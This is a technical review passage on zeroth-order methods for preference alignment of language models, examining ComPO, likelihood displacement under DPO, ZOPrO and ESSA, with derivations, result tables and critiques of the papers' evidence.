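Unlike the tasks above, which have right answers, a preference pair only ranks two responses. ComPO, the most developed zeroth-order method for preference pairs, targets a problem that DPO can cause called likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less probable. Chen, Chen and colleagues presented the method in *ComPO* (2025), and the same group extended it in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. ComPO refines models already trained with backpropagation, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO or a variant of it, so only the refinement avoids the backward pass.

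### Likelihood displacement

Let $a$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and $b$ the gradient of the rejected response's. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $a - b$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$a\cdot(a-b) = |a|^2 - a\cdot b \quad\text{(preferred)}, \qquad b\cdot(a-b) = a\cdot b - |b|^2 \quad\text{(rejected)}$$

The margin between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses always grows, but the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $a \cdot b > |a|^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived this condition in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024). It holds when the two gradients point in similar directions and $b$ is sufficiently longer than $a$, and they often found $b$ to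 be longer. When they ran DPO on a summarization dataset, both log-probabilities tended to fall.

In their experiments with GPT-2, the similarity between the two responses' gradients came from the words the responses shared. The model had to label the sentiment of a tweet. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", DPO raised the probability of the preferred one. When both continued with the same words after the label, DPO lowered the preferred response's probability, and lowered it more when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the differing words pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were closely aligned.

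The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be worse. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. They then used DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely in favour of a very similar one.

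Razin and colleagues also found a way to predict which pairs cause the problem. They sum the model's hidden vectors over each response, giving $H_c$ for the preferred response and $H_r$ for the rejected one, and score each pair as $H_c \cdot H_r - |H_c|^2$. This has the same form as the condition above, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Subsets of pairs with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred response's probability, whereas the number of edits between the two texts was a poor predictor. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores kept refusal rates from falling. Adding a supervised loss also did so, but raised refusal rates less.

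*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that average log-probabilities fall on test data as well as training data. The fall can be harmless, since the probability may go to equally good answers. Razin and colleagues suggest that this often happens in general instruction-following, where DPO works well.

### The comparison oracle

Filtering removes the problematic pairs from training, whereas ComPO is designed to learn from them without the DPO loss. It relies on a comparison oracle, a procedure that takes two settings of the parameters and returns only which is better. The oracle counts a perturbation as a success if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected response less likely. Every other outcome is a failure, including one where both responses become less likely but the margin between them grows.

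The direction in which this rule moves the model on average follows from some geometry. The derivation below is not in either ComPO paper. To first order, a small random perturbation $z$ changes the two log-probabilities by $z \cdot a$ and $z \cdot b$, so it succeeds when $z \cdot a > 0$ and $z \cdot b < 0$. Only the part of $z$ in the plane of $a$ and $b$ matters. In that plane, the successful directions form a wedge. Its opening equals the angle $\varphi$ between $a$ and $b$, and its midline points along

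$$\frac{a}{|a|} - \frac{b}{|b|}$$

ComPO adds up the successful perturbations and subtracts the failed ones. Random directions average to zero, so the failures average to the opposite of the successes, and the expected step lies along the midline. This step changes the preferred log-probability in proportion to $|a|(1 - \cos\varphi)$, which is never negative, and the rejected one in proportion to $-|b|(1 - \cos\varphi)$, which is never positive.

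Suppose that $|a| = 1$, $|b| = 2$ and the angle between them is 30 degrees, so that $a \cdot b$ is about 1.73.

| Direction of the step | Change in the preferred response | Change in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: $a - b$ | −0.73 | −2.27 |
| ComPO's average: $a/\lvert a\rvert - b/\lvert b\rvert$ | +0.13 | −0.27 |

The normalized step protects the preferred response, but in this example it widens the margin only 63% as fast as DPO does for steps of equal length.

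The protection comes from dividing each gradient by its length, which backpropagation can do too. Yuan and colleagues point out that weighting the two log-probabilities in inverse proportion to the lengths of their gradients satisfies both of their conditions. This weighting gives the same direction as ComPO's average step. An ordinary zeroth-order method such as SPSA would not have this protection when minimizing the DPO loss, because its gradient estimate is, on average, close to the DPO gradient.

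### The practical algorithm

ComPO first sorts the training pairs with the reference model. It calls a pair "noisy" if the log-probabilities of the two responses differ by at most 3. The label refers only to this small margin and does not mean that the judge was wrong. In the main experiments, DPO trains on the remaining pairs with backpropagation, and ComPO then makes one pass over 100 of the noisy ones. For each pair, it goes through these steps:

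1. Compute the log-probabilities of both responses under the current model.
2. Draw $m$ random directions of length 1 and shift the weights a small distance along each in turn. $m$ is 1,600 for Mistral-7B and 1,800 for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.
3. Check whether each shifted model passes the oracle's test.
4. Add up the successful directions, subtract the failed ones, and scale the result to length 1.
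5. Set all small entries of the result to zero. For Mistral-7B, the cut-off is 0.00022, which leaves about 1% of the entries.
6. If more than 20% of the directions succeeded, move the weights along the result, with a step size proportional to the success rate. Otherwise, skip the pair.

The perturbations and updates affect only the output layer, the matrix that turns the network's last hidden vector into a score for each possible token. In Mistral-7B, this matrix has about 130 million weights, and an update changes about 1.5 million of them.

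Even with 1,600 directions, a single update is mostly noise. If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, the cosine between the sum in step 4 and its expected direction is about 0.002. The guarantee for the preferred response therefore applies to the average step, and any single step can still lower that response's likelihood. In a completely random direction with 130 million entries, about 1.2% would exceed the cut-off of 0.00022, which is close to the share that ComPO keeps, so the cut-off does not show that the true gradient is sparse.

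A full run needs a lot of computation for only 100 pairs. Each of the 1,600 perturbed models scores both responses in a pair, so one pair takes 3,200 evaluations and a full run takes about 320,000. For Llama-3-8B, a full run takes about 360,000. An efficient implementation could compute the hidden vectors once per response and repeat only the final matrix multiplication. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* reports that 600 perturbations of Mistral-7B-Instruct took 50 seconds on 30 A40 GPUs. At that rate, 100 pairs with 1,600 perturbations each would take 3.7 hours, or about 110 GPU-hours.

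Random perturbations are also unnecessary for this particular layer. If $h$ is the hidden vector and $W_v$ the row of output weights for token $v$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial W_v} = \big(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - \pi(v)\big)\, h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the token that actually occurs and 0 for all others. The forward pass already produces both $\pi(v)$ and $h$. Summing over the tokens of a response gives its output-layer gradient exactly, without going back through the rest of the network. Two forward passes per pair would therefore be enough to compute the direction that ComPO estimates from 3,200 evaluations. Perturbation would save a backward pass only if ComPO also trained deeper layers.

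ComPO peaked at about 23 GB of memory per GPU on Llama-3-8B, compared with 77 GB for DPO, but the measurements used different types of GPU. Running the whole pipeline also requires enough memory for DPO, so the saving applies to someone who starts from a published DPO model.

### The convergence theorem and the success counts

The theorem covers a basic version of ComPO that perturbs all $d$ parameters and solves an exact optimization problem to combine the answers. It assumes that there is a smooth function $f$, unknown to the optimizer, that satisfies two conditions:

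- The oracle reports a success exactly when the perturbation lowers $f$.
- The gradient of $f$ is nearly sparse, in the sense that $\|\nabla f\|_1 \le \sqrt{s}\,\|\nabla f\|$ for some $s$ much smaller than $d$.

Let $\ell$ be the largest curvature of $f$ and $\Delta$ a bound on how far $f$ starts above its lowest value. With probability at least $1 - \Lambda$, the run then reaches a point where the gradient of $f$ is shorter than $\epsilon$, after a number of comparisons of order

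$$\left(1 + \frac{\ell\Delta}{\epsilon^2}\right)\left(s \log\frac{2d}{s} + \log\frac{2 + \ell\Delta/\epsilon^2}{\Lambda}\right)$$

The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters, far more slowly than the bounds for learning from rankings or noisy judgments. This improvement depends on sparsity. Ignoring constants, 1,600 comparisons per step would suit an $s$ of about 100, but the practical algorithm changes 1.5 million weights. The theorem also assumes one fixed set of pairs, while the practical algorithm takes a new pair at each step. Since $f$ is unknown, nobody can tell which point of the run has the small gradient.

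More seriously, the first condition almost never holds. Suppose a small perturbation makes both responses more likely. The oracle reports a failure, so $f$ has not fallen. Moving back makes both responses less likely, which is also a failure, so $f$ has not fallen that way either. Therefore $f$ has the same value at both points. Unless $a$ and $b$ point in exactly opposite directions, a range of perturbations moves both responses the same way. A smooth function that is flat along all these directions has a gradient of zero. The theorem would then guarantee only that the gradient of $f$ is small at a point where it is already zero.

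ComPO's measurements also suggest that the oracle does not follow one smooth function. If it did, about half of small perturbations would succeed wherever the gradient is not zero, because reversing a failure would give a success. Chen and colleagues counted the successes for ten noisy pairs in eight runs each, and the averages range from 242 to 591 per pair. They do not report the total number of perturbations with these counts, but if it was 1,600, their setting for Mistral-7B, the success rates were 15% to 37%. The extended paper uses 3,300 in some ablations, but with that total the 20% rule would have rejected all ten pairs.

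By the geometry above, the success rate should be $\varphi/360°$, so these rates correspond to angles between about 54 and 133 degrees. Rounding could explain some of the failures, since the oracle counts a perturbation that makes no measurable difference as a failure.

The same formula puts the 20% rule's cutoff at an angle of 72 degrees between the two gradients, so ComPO tends to skip pairs with smaller angles. Three of the ten pairs fall below 20% on average, and the 30-degree example would too, with an expected success rate of about 8%. But these are the pairs on which DPO is most likely to lower the preferred response's probability. At 72 degrees or more, a DPO step on the output layer lowers it only if the rejected gradient is at least 3.2 times as long as the preferred one. The rule therefore removes many of the cases that motivated ComPO. However, DPO normally trains all the weights,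 and the angles may be different in the other layers.

### Results on chat benchmarks

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs labelled by AI, and three benchmarks with AI judges. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo itself, and its length-controlled version corrects for answer length. Arena-Hard measures wins against an older GPT-4 and does not correct for length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10 for answers to a question and a follow-up. The ComPO columns below show averages over five runs, with the best run's score in brackets for AlpacaEval 2.

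| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | ComPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | ComPO | MT-Bench: DPO | ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.7 | 11.0 (11.7) | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.79 | 5.70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1 | 25.0 (26.2) | 14.4 | 9.9 | 5.86 | 7.66 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.1 | 4.7 (5.4) | 12.1 | 11.5 | 6.23 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6 | 34.2 (35.8) | 22.9 | 22.8 | 7.93 | 7.99 |

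The length-controlled scores rose for all four models, by 0.5 to 1.6 points on average. The headline gains are about twice as large because the main table of the 2025 paper shows the best of five runs. The extended paper repeats those figures without labelling them as the best runs. ComPO's standard deviation between runs was 0.4 to 1.0 points, but no spread is reported for the DPO scores. The small average gains are therefore plausible but not strongly supported.

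Mistral-7B-Instruct's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4 to 10.5 in the best run and 9.9 on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the judge favours long answers and the average length fell from 513 to 468. But the model's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate, which is also not adjusted for length, rose from 16.7% to an average of 17.5%. The choice of judge seems to matter more. When *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* used GPT-4.1 as the Arena-Hard judge, DPO scored 10.4 and ComPO averaged 10.8.

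The same model's jump on MT-Bench is hard to believe. DPO had raised its score by only 0.2 points, and ComPO then added about 1.9 by using 100 pairs to update a small part of one layer. No other model's score changed by more than 0.1 during the ComPO stage. Neither paper explains the jump. One possible cause is that the DPO and ComPO evaluations used different settings, such as different prompt formats. The SimPO version of Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 7.62 without ComPO, and 7.64 with it.

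SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length. ComPO improved the length-controlled scores of published SimPO models by 0.8 to 2.1 points. On Arena-Hard, it added about 1 point for two models and nothing for the third, Gemma-2-9B. These results are reported without a measure of spread.

There is little direct evidence on likelihood displacement. Chen and colleagues give log-probabilities for one training pair on each of two models, with three trials at each of two step sizes. In the clearest case, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of the preferred response rose from −46.761 to −46.728, making it about 3% more likely, and that of the rejected response fell from −47.410 to −47.520, making it about 10% less likely. On Gemma-2-9B, the log-probabilities changed by at most about 0.01. The 2025 paper describes the results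 for Mistral-7B as "mixed". These measurements show that an update can have its intended effect on the pair that produced it, but not whether the effect extends to other pairs. Chen and colleagues did not test refusals, where Razin and colleagues found the worst damage, and they leave safety and truthfulness to future work.

### What the ablations show

The extended paper varies ComPO's settings on Mistral-7B-Instruct, starting from a DPO model with a length-controlled score of 23.9. The scores below are averages over repeated runs.

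| Change | Length-controlled score |
|---|---|
| 800 perturbations per pair | 24.7 |
| 1,600 | 25.0 |
| 3,300 | 25.9 |
| 5,400 | 26.5 |
| 1,600, also perturbing parts of the last two layers below the output | 26.0 |
| 3,300, without a cut-off for small entries | 23.4 |
| 3,300, with 300 pairs instead of 100 | 26.3 |

More perturbations help, as expected if they make the direction more accurate, but nearly seven times the computation adds only 1.8 points. The cut-off makes a large difference, and without it the model ends slightly below where it started. It might help because the gradients are sparse or because it shortens the step. The algorithm does not restore the update's length after removing the small entries, so if the entries are roughly normally distributed, the step shrinks to about 0.3 of its original length. A shorter step without a cut-off might do as well, but the ablation does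 not test this.

Sorting the pairs before DPO made little difference. ComPO raised the model's score from 24.1 to 27.0 after DPO on all the pairs, and from 23.9 to 27.1 after DPO on only the clean pairs.

The most useful missing baseline is a gradient method on the same 100 pairs. A DPO step restricted to the output layer would show whether the comparison rule does better than the ordinary loss, and a normalized gradient step would show whether the random perturbations contribute anything. Without these baselines, it remains possible that a little extra training on these pairs would produce the same gains with any method.

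### The online version

The original ComPO has no KL penalty and no other direct control on drift from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* adds one without collecting new preference labels. At each step, the current model generates $B$ responses to unlabelled prompts, and the algorithm computes their average log-ratio per token:

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x_j) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x_j)}{|y_j|}, \qquad \gamma_t = \frac{\gamma}{1 + \rho\,\max(\hat d - \tau,\, 0)}$$

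Here $|y_j|$ is the length of a response, $\gamma$ the normal step size and $\rho$ the damping strength. Once the measured drift exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the steps become shorter. A second addition, replay, retests preference pairs that recently passed the 20% rule, using new perturbations.

These are the length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each column adds one component to the column before it.

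| Model | DPO | ComPO | Damping | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.3 | 16.2 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.7 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 38.3 | 40.0 | 42.1 | 42.6 |

Arena-Hard scores rose at every stage too, most sharply for Gemma-3-4B-it, where damping raised the score from 57.7 to 63.3. The scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Damping shortens update steps but never changes their direction, so its benefit suggests that the original steps were too long. Comparing damping with a smaller fixed step size would show whether measuring drift adds anything. The paper does not report the models' final KL divergence, so readers cannot compare the methods at equal drift.

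The paper's guarantee for online training applies to a stricter algorithm, which computes the KL divergence of each proposed model exactly and rejects the model if the divergence exceeds a limit. If no policy within that limit makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does, then the KL-penalized reward is within $C\sqrt{\mathrm{err}}$ of the best achievable under the limit. Here $\mathrm{err}$ measures how far the reward differences between responses implied by the policy are from the true ones. The theorem does not show that ComPO makes this error small. The practical version has no hard limit, and it checks the current model instead of the proposed one.

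### Plain zeroth-order training on the DPO loss

No one appears to have published a run of plain MeZO or SPSA on the DPO loss, although this would be the simplest way to test whether forward passes can replace backpropagation on preference pairs. Malladi and colleagues optimized supervised losses, accuracy and F1. Galatolo and colleagues describe their method, ZOPrO, as the first zeroth-order work on preference optimization for language models, but their main results concern reward signals. The ComPO papers compare ComPO with DPO and SimPO but not with another zeroth-order optimizer.

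Such a run would need little compute per step. With stored reference log-probabilities, each MeZO step on a pair would need four response evaluations, two for each perturbed model, compared with ComPO's 3,200. The run should start from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no DPO, because ComPO's results don't show how much a zeroth-order method can learn from preferences without earlier preference training. It should also track the log-probability of the preferred responses to detect likelihood displacement.

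## Experiments against a learned reward model

Training against a reward model does not limit the optimizer to a fixed set of preference pairs, but each score is partly random because it depends on newly generated responses. ZOPrO, ESSA and EvoPref each train a language model this way without a backward pass through the policy. All three still rely on a starting policy and a reward model that were trained with backpropagation.

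### Noise from newly generated responses

SPSA divides the difference between two scores by $2\epsilon$, which magnifies any random error in the scores. Suppose rewards for the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1, and each perturbed model answers 64 prompts. Each model's average reward has a random error of about 0.125, and the difference between the two averages has an error of about 0.18. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the error in the estimated slope is about 88. In supervised or DPO training, both perturbed models score the same text, so this error does not arise.

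In *The Cost of Mismatch*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training about a million LoRA parameters on GSM8K problems. When each evaluation used new responses, the noise variance per parameter was about 230 at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 24,900 at $\epsilon = 0.001$, close to the $1/\epsilon^2$ growth that their theory predicts. With a supervised loss and the same data in both evaluations, the variance stayed between 0.02 and 0.03.

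They then trained the model with ZO-GRPO, a version of GRPO that estimates its gradient from pairs of evaluations. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.6% when both evaluations used the same stored responses, but fell to 44.8% when the two evaluations used different responses. Reusing responses changes the objective slightly because the responses come from an older policy, but PPO and GRPO also reuse responses this way. ZO-GRPO needed 5.2 GB of memory, compared with 12.0 GB for GRPO.

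Their preferred method, ZO-BOLT, samples responses from the reference model only once, gives those with higher rewards more weight, and runs a zeroth-order optimizer on the weighted supervised loss. On six combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, it recovered between 21% and 98% of the gain that backpropagation achieved on the same loss. The rewards came from checking whether answers were correct, a setting in which Chen and colleagues describe first-order methods as still the default. The method would also work with a reward model's scores, though the policy could learn only from responses that the reference model already gives.

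Another way to reduce the noise, which they do not test, is to give both perturbed models the same prompts and the same random numbers for choosing tokens. Each model still samples correctly from its own distribution, and the two responses are identical more often as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The variance should then grow roughly as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. Greedy decoding removes the sampling noise, but it trains the policy's most probable response instead of its average one.

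### ZOPrO's perturbations

Galatolo and colleagues designed ZOPrO after studying how two first-order methods, online DPO and RLOO, change the weights of Llama-3.2-1B. Online DPO trains on newly generated response pairs, while RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others. The researchers had also tried PPO, but the model collapsed into ending its responses immediately.

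In each training iteration, the policy trained against the current reward model and then generated two responses per prompt. A larger Llama model picked the better response, and the reward model learned from these new pairs. The updates to the policy and the reward model were nearly orthogonal, with most angles within about 5 degrees of 90. These angles were computed from weights compressed to 10,000 dimensions, but the updates were also consistently orthogonal in a check on the original weights.

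This finding carries little information, because two unrelated updates would also be expected to be nearly orthogonal. The LoRA matrices in this experiment have about 45 million parameters, and the angle between two random directions in a space of that size is typically within a hundredth of a degree of a right angle.

ZOPrO uses the finding to choose its perturbations. Let $\Delta\pi$ be the policy's change over the previous iteration, and let $u$ be random noise with its component along the reward model's last update removed. The perturbation is

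$$z = \alpha\,\Delta\pi + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\frac{\|\Delta\pi\|}{\|u\|}\;u$$

where $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 during each iteration. ZOPrO then applies the usual SPSA formula to the RLOO objective.

Removing one direction out of 45 million barely changes the noise, so the useful part of the perturbation must be $\Delta\pi$. For small $\epsilon$, the average update is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] \approx \alpha^2\,(\Delta\pi \cdot g)\,\Delta\pi \;+\; (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{\|\Delta\pi\|^2}{d-1}\;g_\perp$$

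where $g$ is the true gradient and $g_\perp$ is the part of it orthogonal to the reward model's update. Even at $\alpha = 0.1$, the gradient's component along the previous update counts about 450,000 times as much as a component in any other direction. For most of an iteration, ZOPrO is therefore testing whether to go further along the last update or to back up, with random noise added.

That would work well if consecutive policy updates pointed in similar directions. Galatolo and colleagues say the updates do, but report no angle or correlation between them. They also do not explain what serves as $\Delta\pi$ in the first iteration. If it came from a first-order run, ZOPrO would partly be continuing in a direction that backpropagation had found.

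The best setting for $\epsilon$ was 0.00001. Taken literally, the formula with this setting shifts the policy by a hundred-thousandth of the length of its previous update. All runs used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Rounding would erase most of such a small change unless the code kept the LoRA matrices at higher precision.

### ZOPrO's results

The table shows the change in average reward over one iteration from the same starting point, with the time taken on four A100 GPUs.

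| Task | PPO | RLOO | ZOPrO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | −0.40 in 5 h 30 min | +0.50 in 5 h | +0.25 in 1 h 20 min |
| Summarization | +0.70 in 49 min | +0.15 in 42 min | +0.17 in 14 min |
| English-German translation | +0.11 in 1 h 15 min | +0.20 in 36 min | +0.15 in 6 min |
| Peak memory | 18 GB | 18.5 GB | 12 GB |

The paper's text describes ZOPrO's gains as the lowest, but its table shows ZOPrO second on every task. ZOPrO achieved half of the best first-order gain on dialogue, a quarter on summarization and three quarters on translation. It gained more reward per minute than RLOO on all three tasks, though PPO was slightly faster than ZOPrO on summarization. ZOPrO's speed advantage was smaller against online DPO, which took 1 hour 49 minutes for the dialogue iteration, so ZOPrO was only 27% faster. The paper does not report online DPO's reward.

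The first-order baselines may have been weak. Galatolo and colleagues searched over learning rates and perturbation sizes for ZOPrO but used one fixed learning rate for the other methods, and PPO made the dialogue model worse. They do not report repeated runs, KL divergence or scores from an independent judge, and they acknowledge that their evaluation is limited. Responses were at most 53 tokens long.

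The sample outputs show why reward alone is weak evidence. In one German translation, a man "tests" against someone instead of testifying against him, and the sentence makes little sense. Yet the reward model gave it 2.67, the higher of the two scores shown.

ZOPrO's policy updates use only forward passes, but its reward model is the same size as the policy and learns from new pairs after every iteration. The paper doesn't describe a forward-only way to train the reward model, so a device running the whole loop would still need backpropagation.

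### How ESSA works

*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reduces the search to a few thousand numbers instead of guiding perturbations through millions of dimensions. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ with backpropagation. ESSA then applies a singular value decomposition to each matrix, factoring it as $U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ and $V$ form pairs of directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds a strength for each pair, called a singular value.

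ESSA freezes the singular vectors of each LoRA factor and adjusts only the singular values. For Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA rank 8, that means adjusting 1,792 numbers, since the model has 28 layers, with four attention matrices per layer, two factors per matrix and eight singular values per factor.

This number is small enough for CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that tracks how parameters vary together. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by reward, then moves the distribution's centre towards the best ones and adapts its shape. CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so multiplying all the rewards by ten would not affect the search.

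ESSA can strengthen, weaken or reverse the directions the LoRA matrices learned during supervised fine-tuning, but it cannot add new ones. On GSM8K, ESSA raised accuracy from 0.777 to 0.838 in 37 steps. When random directions replaced the learned ones, it still achieved about three quarters of that gain, reaching 0.823. The amount of supervised data also made little difference. ESSA's final accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was between 0.699 and 0.728 after fine-tuning on anywhere from 5% to 100% of the available examples.

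ESSA needs only forward passes during the search, so the model's weights can stay in 4-bit form. Using 4-bit weights lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's MATH500 accuracy from 0.845 to 0.834. It also let each GPU test one candidate of a 72-billion-parameter model. That larger model averaged 44.7 across six mathematics benchmarks with ESSA and 44.5 with LoRA-GRPO, which is GRPO restricted to LoRA matrices.

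### ESSA on preference rewards

HelpSteer2 is a dataset for training helpful assistants. Korotyshova and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B against ArmoRM, a published reward model. Supervised fine-tuning brought the average reward to 1.815. Each method then ran for four hours on eight GPUs.

| LoRA rank | ESSA's final reward | LoRA-GRPO's final reward | ESSA's responses | LoRA-GRPO's responses |
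|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.909 | 3.130 | 144,000 | 163,840 |
| 16 | 2.913 | 3.220 | 126,000 | 163,840 |
| 32 | 2.874 | 3.089 | 126,000 | 163,840 |

ESSA achieved 78 to 83% of LoRA-GRPO's gain with 12 to 23% fewer generated responses. This contradicts the abstract's claim that ESSA "matches or exceeds LoRA-GRPO" in the reported LoRA comparisons. A better-tuned baseline could widen the gap, because the published learning-rate searches for LoRA-GRPO cover GSM8K and IFEval but not HelpSteer2.

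For rank 16, the paper also compares the models at the end of training.

| | Before | ESSA | LoRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.815 | 2.913 | 3.220 |
| Mean response length | 626 | 745 | 722 |
| Generation entropy | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Share of distinct word pairs | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| Relative change in the LoRA update | 0 | 2.403 | 4.233 |

Responses grew 19% longer with ESSA and 15% longer with LoRA-GRPO, although ESSA's gain in reward was smaller. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its token choices, hardly changed with ESSA but tripled with LoRA-GRPO. ESSA also changed the weights less.

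ESSA drifted less partly because it gained less reward. A fairer comparison would measure LoRA-GRPO at the point where its reward was about 2.9, which it must have passed on its way to 3.2. The difference in reward probably does not explain all of the difference in drift, since ESSA made over three quarters of LoRA-GRPO's gain with only 7% of its rise in entropy. But ESSA can change only a few thousand strengths, so its small drift could come from this restriction instead of from the absence of backpropagation. The paper reports no KL divergence, and without released weights nobody else can measure it.

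Both methods also tripled the share of distinct word pairs. The fine-tuned model may have been very repetitive at the start, so some of the reward gain may have come from reducing repetition.

The second preference experiment used Mistral-7B, the HH-RLHF dialogues and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. ESSA reached a higher reward than LoRA-GRPO, but when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses side by side, it preferred each model's responses in 12% of cases and called the remaining 76% ties. ESSA's extra reward therefore brought no visible improvement over LoRA-GRPO's responses. The test may not be very sensitive, and without a comparison to the starting model, it doesn't show whether either method improved the responses.

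First-order training has stronger evidence from outside the reward model. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against a learned reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. GRPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 59.4% to 77.1%, and the paper's own method, DPPO, reached 80.9%. These figures are for step 150, because later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower win rates. Quality can therefore decline even when the final reward is higher, and final reward is the main result for ZOPrO and for ESSA on HelpSteer2.

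### Instruction following and sample use

IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Its reward comes from rules, not a learned model, but this experiment includes more baselines than the preference experiments. The table also includes GSM8K, which has a checkable reward too. All runs used eight GPUs, for four hours on IFEval and two hours on GSM8K.

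| Method | IFEval accuracy | Responses generated | GSM8K accuracy | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.451 | | 0.723 | |
| ESSA | 0.555 | 1,764,000 | 0.867 | 489,600 |
| Online DPO | 0.559 | 602,112 | 0.818 | 401,408 |
| PPO | 0.559 | 51,200 | 0.791 | 15,360 |
| LoRA-GRPO | 0.483 | 122,880 | 0.823 | 184,320 |
| Full-parameter GRPO | 0.692 | 143,360 | 0.870 | 94,208 |

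On IFEval, ESSA beat LoRA-GRPO by 7 points but only tied with PPO and online DPO, which also trained LoRA matrices. LoRA-GRPO was an unusually weak baseline here. Full-parameter GRPO, which skipped supervised fine-tuning, scored 14 points higher than ESSA.

Each response received one score, so the response counts are also reward query counts. ESSA used 14 times as many queries as LoRA-GRPO on IFEval and 34 times as many as PPO. These totals cover whole runs, but ESSA had nearly stopped improving after the first hour. That hour alone would account for about 440,000 responses, more than eight times PPO's total.

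In a separate GSM8K comparison at LoRA rank 8, ESSA matched LoRA-GRPO without needing more responses. ESSA scored 0.853 with 201,600 responses and LoRA-GRPO scored 0.847 with 204,800, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. ESSA's 4-point lead in the table, at rank 16, is therefore partly due to LoRA-GRPO scoring lower at rank 16 than at rank 8.

### Wall-clock time

The paper's main speed claim comes from training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics until it reached an accuracy of 0.835 on MATH500.

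| GPUs | ESSA (minutes) | LoRA-GRPO (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 206 | 394 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 111 | 210 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 31 | 178 | 5.8 |
| 128 | 20 | 153 | 7.8 |

On 128 GPUs, an ESSA step took 236 seconds and a LoRA-GRPO step took 361. Both spent about 188 seconds generating text, although ESSA generated 32,768 responses and LoRA-GRPO only 4,096. LoRA-GRPO's fixed batch left each GPU with 32 responses, too few to keep it busy, and Korotyshova and colleagues did not try a larger batch. LoRA-GRPO's backward pass and exchange of gradients between GPUs took 67 seconds, about half of the difference in step time.

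Faster steps explain only a factor of 1.5 in ESSA's 7.8-fold speed advantage on 128 GPUs. The rest comes from ESSA needing fewer steps, and the step counts are less reliable. Dividing total time by step time gives about 5 steps for ESSA and 25 for LoRA-GRPO, while the response counts on 16 GPUs imply 19 and 50 with the same settings. Adding GPUs should not change how many steps a method needs, so chance probably played a large part in the difference. With the step counts from 16 GPUs, ESSA's advantage on 128 GPUs would be about fourfold.

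The rewards in this test were simple answer checks. Korotyshova and colleagues warn that a compute-heavy reward model could cancel the advantage, since ESSA has more responses to score. At 128 GPUs, it scores 224 more responses per GPU in each step, so its steps would no longer be faster if scoring took more than about 0.56 seconds per response. An 8-billion-parameter reward model needs one forward pass per response, which should take less than a tenth of a second for 1,000 tokens on an H100 GPU. A large judge model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score could well take longer than 0.56 seconds.

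### Comparing optimizers in the same search space

Korotyshova and colleagues tested whether CMA-ES is essential by replacing it with other forward-only optimizers. All of them adjusted the same singular values of Qwen2.5-7B and used 96 candidate evaluations per step.

| Optimizer | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.780 | 0.420 |
| MeZO | 0.826 | 0.472 |
| Random search | 0.842 | 0.636 |
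| CMA-ES | 0.867 | 0.706 |
| Plain ES | 0.893 | 0.736 |
| ARS, another random-search method | 0.884 | 0.754 |

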